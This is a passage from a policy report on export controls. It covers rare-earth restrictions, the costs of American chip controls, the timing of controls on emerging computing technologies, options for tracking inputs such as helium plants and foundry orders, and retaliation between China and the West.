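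New suppliers had mixed success. Japanese investors put $250 million into the Australian miner Lynas, and Japan's dependence on Chinese rare earths fell from about 90% to 60% within a decade. The American miner Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015, after prices had collapsed despite China's restrictions. China's share of rare-earth mining fell to about 58% by 2020, but China still dominates refining.

Laura Alfaro and colleagues measured a slower effect. They worked out how much each industry depends on rare earths, then compared patents and exports before and after the restrictions. Outside China, innovation and exports grew in the industries that used rare earths most. The restrictions had encouraged foreign companies to use rare earths more efficiently.

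### What have American chip controls done?

The most detailed study of the costs to American companies is an April 2024 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Matteo Crosignani and colleagues matched Chinese companies on American control lists with their US suppliers, and compared those suppliers with similar companies that had no affected customers. In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares did about 2.5% worse. The suppliers lost an average of $857 million each in market value, and $130 billion in total.

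The suppliers also lost revenue and cut jobs. They became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including ones that were not on any list. The study found no evidence that the suppliers replaced these customers with others at home or in allied countries. It covers technology companies in general, not only chipmakers, and measures the effects on American suppliers, not how much the controls slowed China.

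When Washington required a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company wrote off $4.5 billion and expected to lose $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. In mid-2025 the Financial Times reported that servers with Nvidia's banned B200 chips, smuggled into China, cost about 50% more there than in the United States.

Chinese suppliers grew quickly. Revenue at Naura, China's largest maker of chipmaking equipment, doubled from 14.7 billion yuan in 2022 to 29.8 billion in 2024. Subsidies and a general boom in Chinese factory building account for part of this growth, so the exact contribution of the controls is unknown.

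It is harder to judge whether the controls held back Chinese AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling and better algorithms have weakened the controls, with DeepSeek's cheap, capable models as its main example. But it accepts that the controls limit how much computing Chinese companies have. DeepSeek's success does not show that the controls had no effect, because a company that uses scarce chips well can still do better with more.

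### Should governments act early or wait?

A government that imposes controls early faces few suppliers and little lobbying, and its rival has not yet stockpiled the product. BIS acted early when it set its limit at 34 qubits, which it expected a "near-term generation" of quantum computers to reach. Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, argued more broadly in September 2022 that the United States should keep as large a lead over China as possible in some technologies.

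The Netherlands has withheld EUV lithography machines from China since 2019, before any Chinese chipmaker had received one. Controls on the older immersion machines came in 2023, when Chinese factories already had many, and buyers rushed to order more. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 49% in the first half of 2024. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, but it had not yet produced working chips.

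The consultant Paul Triolo makes the opposite case in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, arguing that officials set limits that soon go out of date. In October 2022 they treated 16- and 14-nanometre logic chips as advanced, when leading factories were already making 7- and 5-nanometre ones. Officials tightened the limits on AI chips a year later because Nvidia had designed new products to fit the old ones, and again in 2025 when they realised how well Nvidia's H20 chip could run trained models. Triolo also says that the controls led China to invest in its own suppliers and cost American companies revenue they needed for research.

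American satellite makers had a similar experience after the United States began to treat commercial satellites as weapons for export purposes in 1999. A European manufacturer responded by selling China satellites without controlled American parts, and Congress loosened the rule in 2013.

A simple calculation shows when early denial works. Suppose a rival starts to build a replacement as soon as the control begins. If the replacement takes R years and the technology becomes useful after L years, the control delays the rival by

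delay = R − L

or not at all if L is larger than R. MIT Lincoln Laboratory took about six years to develop its series of superconducting chip processes. If superconducting computers become useful for AI in ten years, a rival that begins now would have four years to spare. If they become useful in two, it would be four years late.

Controls on EUV lithography worked because the technology would take a rival very long to replace and was already close to use. Most inputs for photonic, superconducting and neuromorphic computers look easier to replace, and China already makes several of them. An early ban would mainly help Beijing choose which inputs to fund. This reasoning assumes that a rival responds immediately, however, and governments often ignore distant problems. Early controls can also protect tacit knowledge that a rival could not easily recreate.

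### Could governments track these goods instead?

Tracking burdens sellers less than a ban does, and it gives buyers less reason to switch suppliers. The 2024 American rule already uses tracking for researchers. More than half of quantum-related degrees from American universities go to temporary residents, and BIS thought that requiring a licence for each Chinese or Russian researcher would be "devastating". It therefore let employers share the controlled technology with most of these researchers, as long as the employers report every year who has access. Employers must also report within 30 days when such a researcher leaves.

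China also tracks AI exports. Its draft came with a temporary requirement to register them, and ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration within days. In the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places.

A register of large helium plants would be practical, because they are few, costly and hard to move. It could also put a rough ceiling on computing. If each switching event in a superconducting circuit gives off 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, a plant that removes 1 kilowatt can support at most

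1,000 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁹) = 5 × 10²¹

events per second. If one 8-bit multiplication and addition takes 10,000 events, which is only a guess, that is about as much arithmetic as 500 H100s can do. Memory and wiring would use some of the cooling, so the real figure would be lower.

The register would not show what the plant cools. Particle accelerators, fusion experiments and quantum computers use the same equipment, so inspectors would have to visit the site or examine its electricity and data connections to find out. They still could not tell whether a superconducting computer was training a language model or simulating the weather. They would learn even less from small coolers, since hospitals buy thousands for MRI scanners.

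Lasers would be hopeless to track for this purpose, because a photonic computer company needs so few of the millions sold each year.

Foundry orders are more useful because the foundry sees the layout. But some telecoms switches also contain large grids of the components that photonic computers use. Suppose a foundry receives 1,000 photonic designs, five of them for computers. If it recognises 95% of the computers and wrongly flags 2% of everything else, it reports

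5 × 0.95 + 995 × 0.02 ≈ 25 designs

of which about 20 are false alarms. Officials could easily check 25 designs, but customers would want assurance that their trade secrets were safe. A register would also miss any foundry whose government did not take part.

Restricting sales can leave a government less informed. According to Triolo, American companies lost much of their insight into Chinese chipmaking when export controls forced them to withdraw staff from Chinese factories. A government that wants to restrict sales and stay informed would have to start the register before the restrictions.

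### Retaliation and the need for allies

China now responds to many Western measures with its own. On 29 September 2025, the United States extended its blacklist to companies owned by firms already on it. Ten days later, China announced new controls on rare earths, batteries and superhard materials. According to Mayer Brown, China presented these controls partly as a response. Both governments later suspended their measures. The American ban on chip-design software earlier that year ended in a similar exchange of concessions.

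Retaliation can hit unrelated industries. In August 2026, after American restrictions on Chinese communications equipment and imports from Xinjiang, China tightened controls on exports of drone-related goods to the United States and placed seven American companies on a sanctions list. It also opened a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers, according to CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026). CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control* (2026) reports that China also put 14 EU organisations on its control list in July, after the EU had listed 14 from China.

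A photonics company could therefore lose its supply of indium phosphide because of a dispute over routers. Triolo expects China's rare-earth licensing to constrain American policy for a decade. Advocates of controls can reply that giving up a useful restriction whenever China threatens to retaliate would invite more threats.

Allies matter because the main Western builders of large helium plants and dilution refrigerators are in Europe. Washington could try to restrict these companies through the American parts or technology they use, but companies can often replace those. Triolo also blames such methods for drawing allies into disputes they did not choose. Chatham House says allies find it hard to plan when American policy keeps changing. President Trump scrapped his predecessor's worldwide chip rule in May 2025 and later relaxed the limits on Nvidia's H200, while Congress was trying to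 tighten them.
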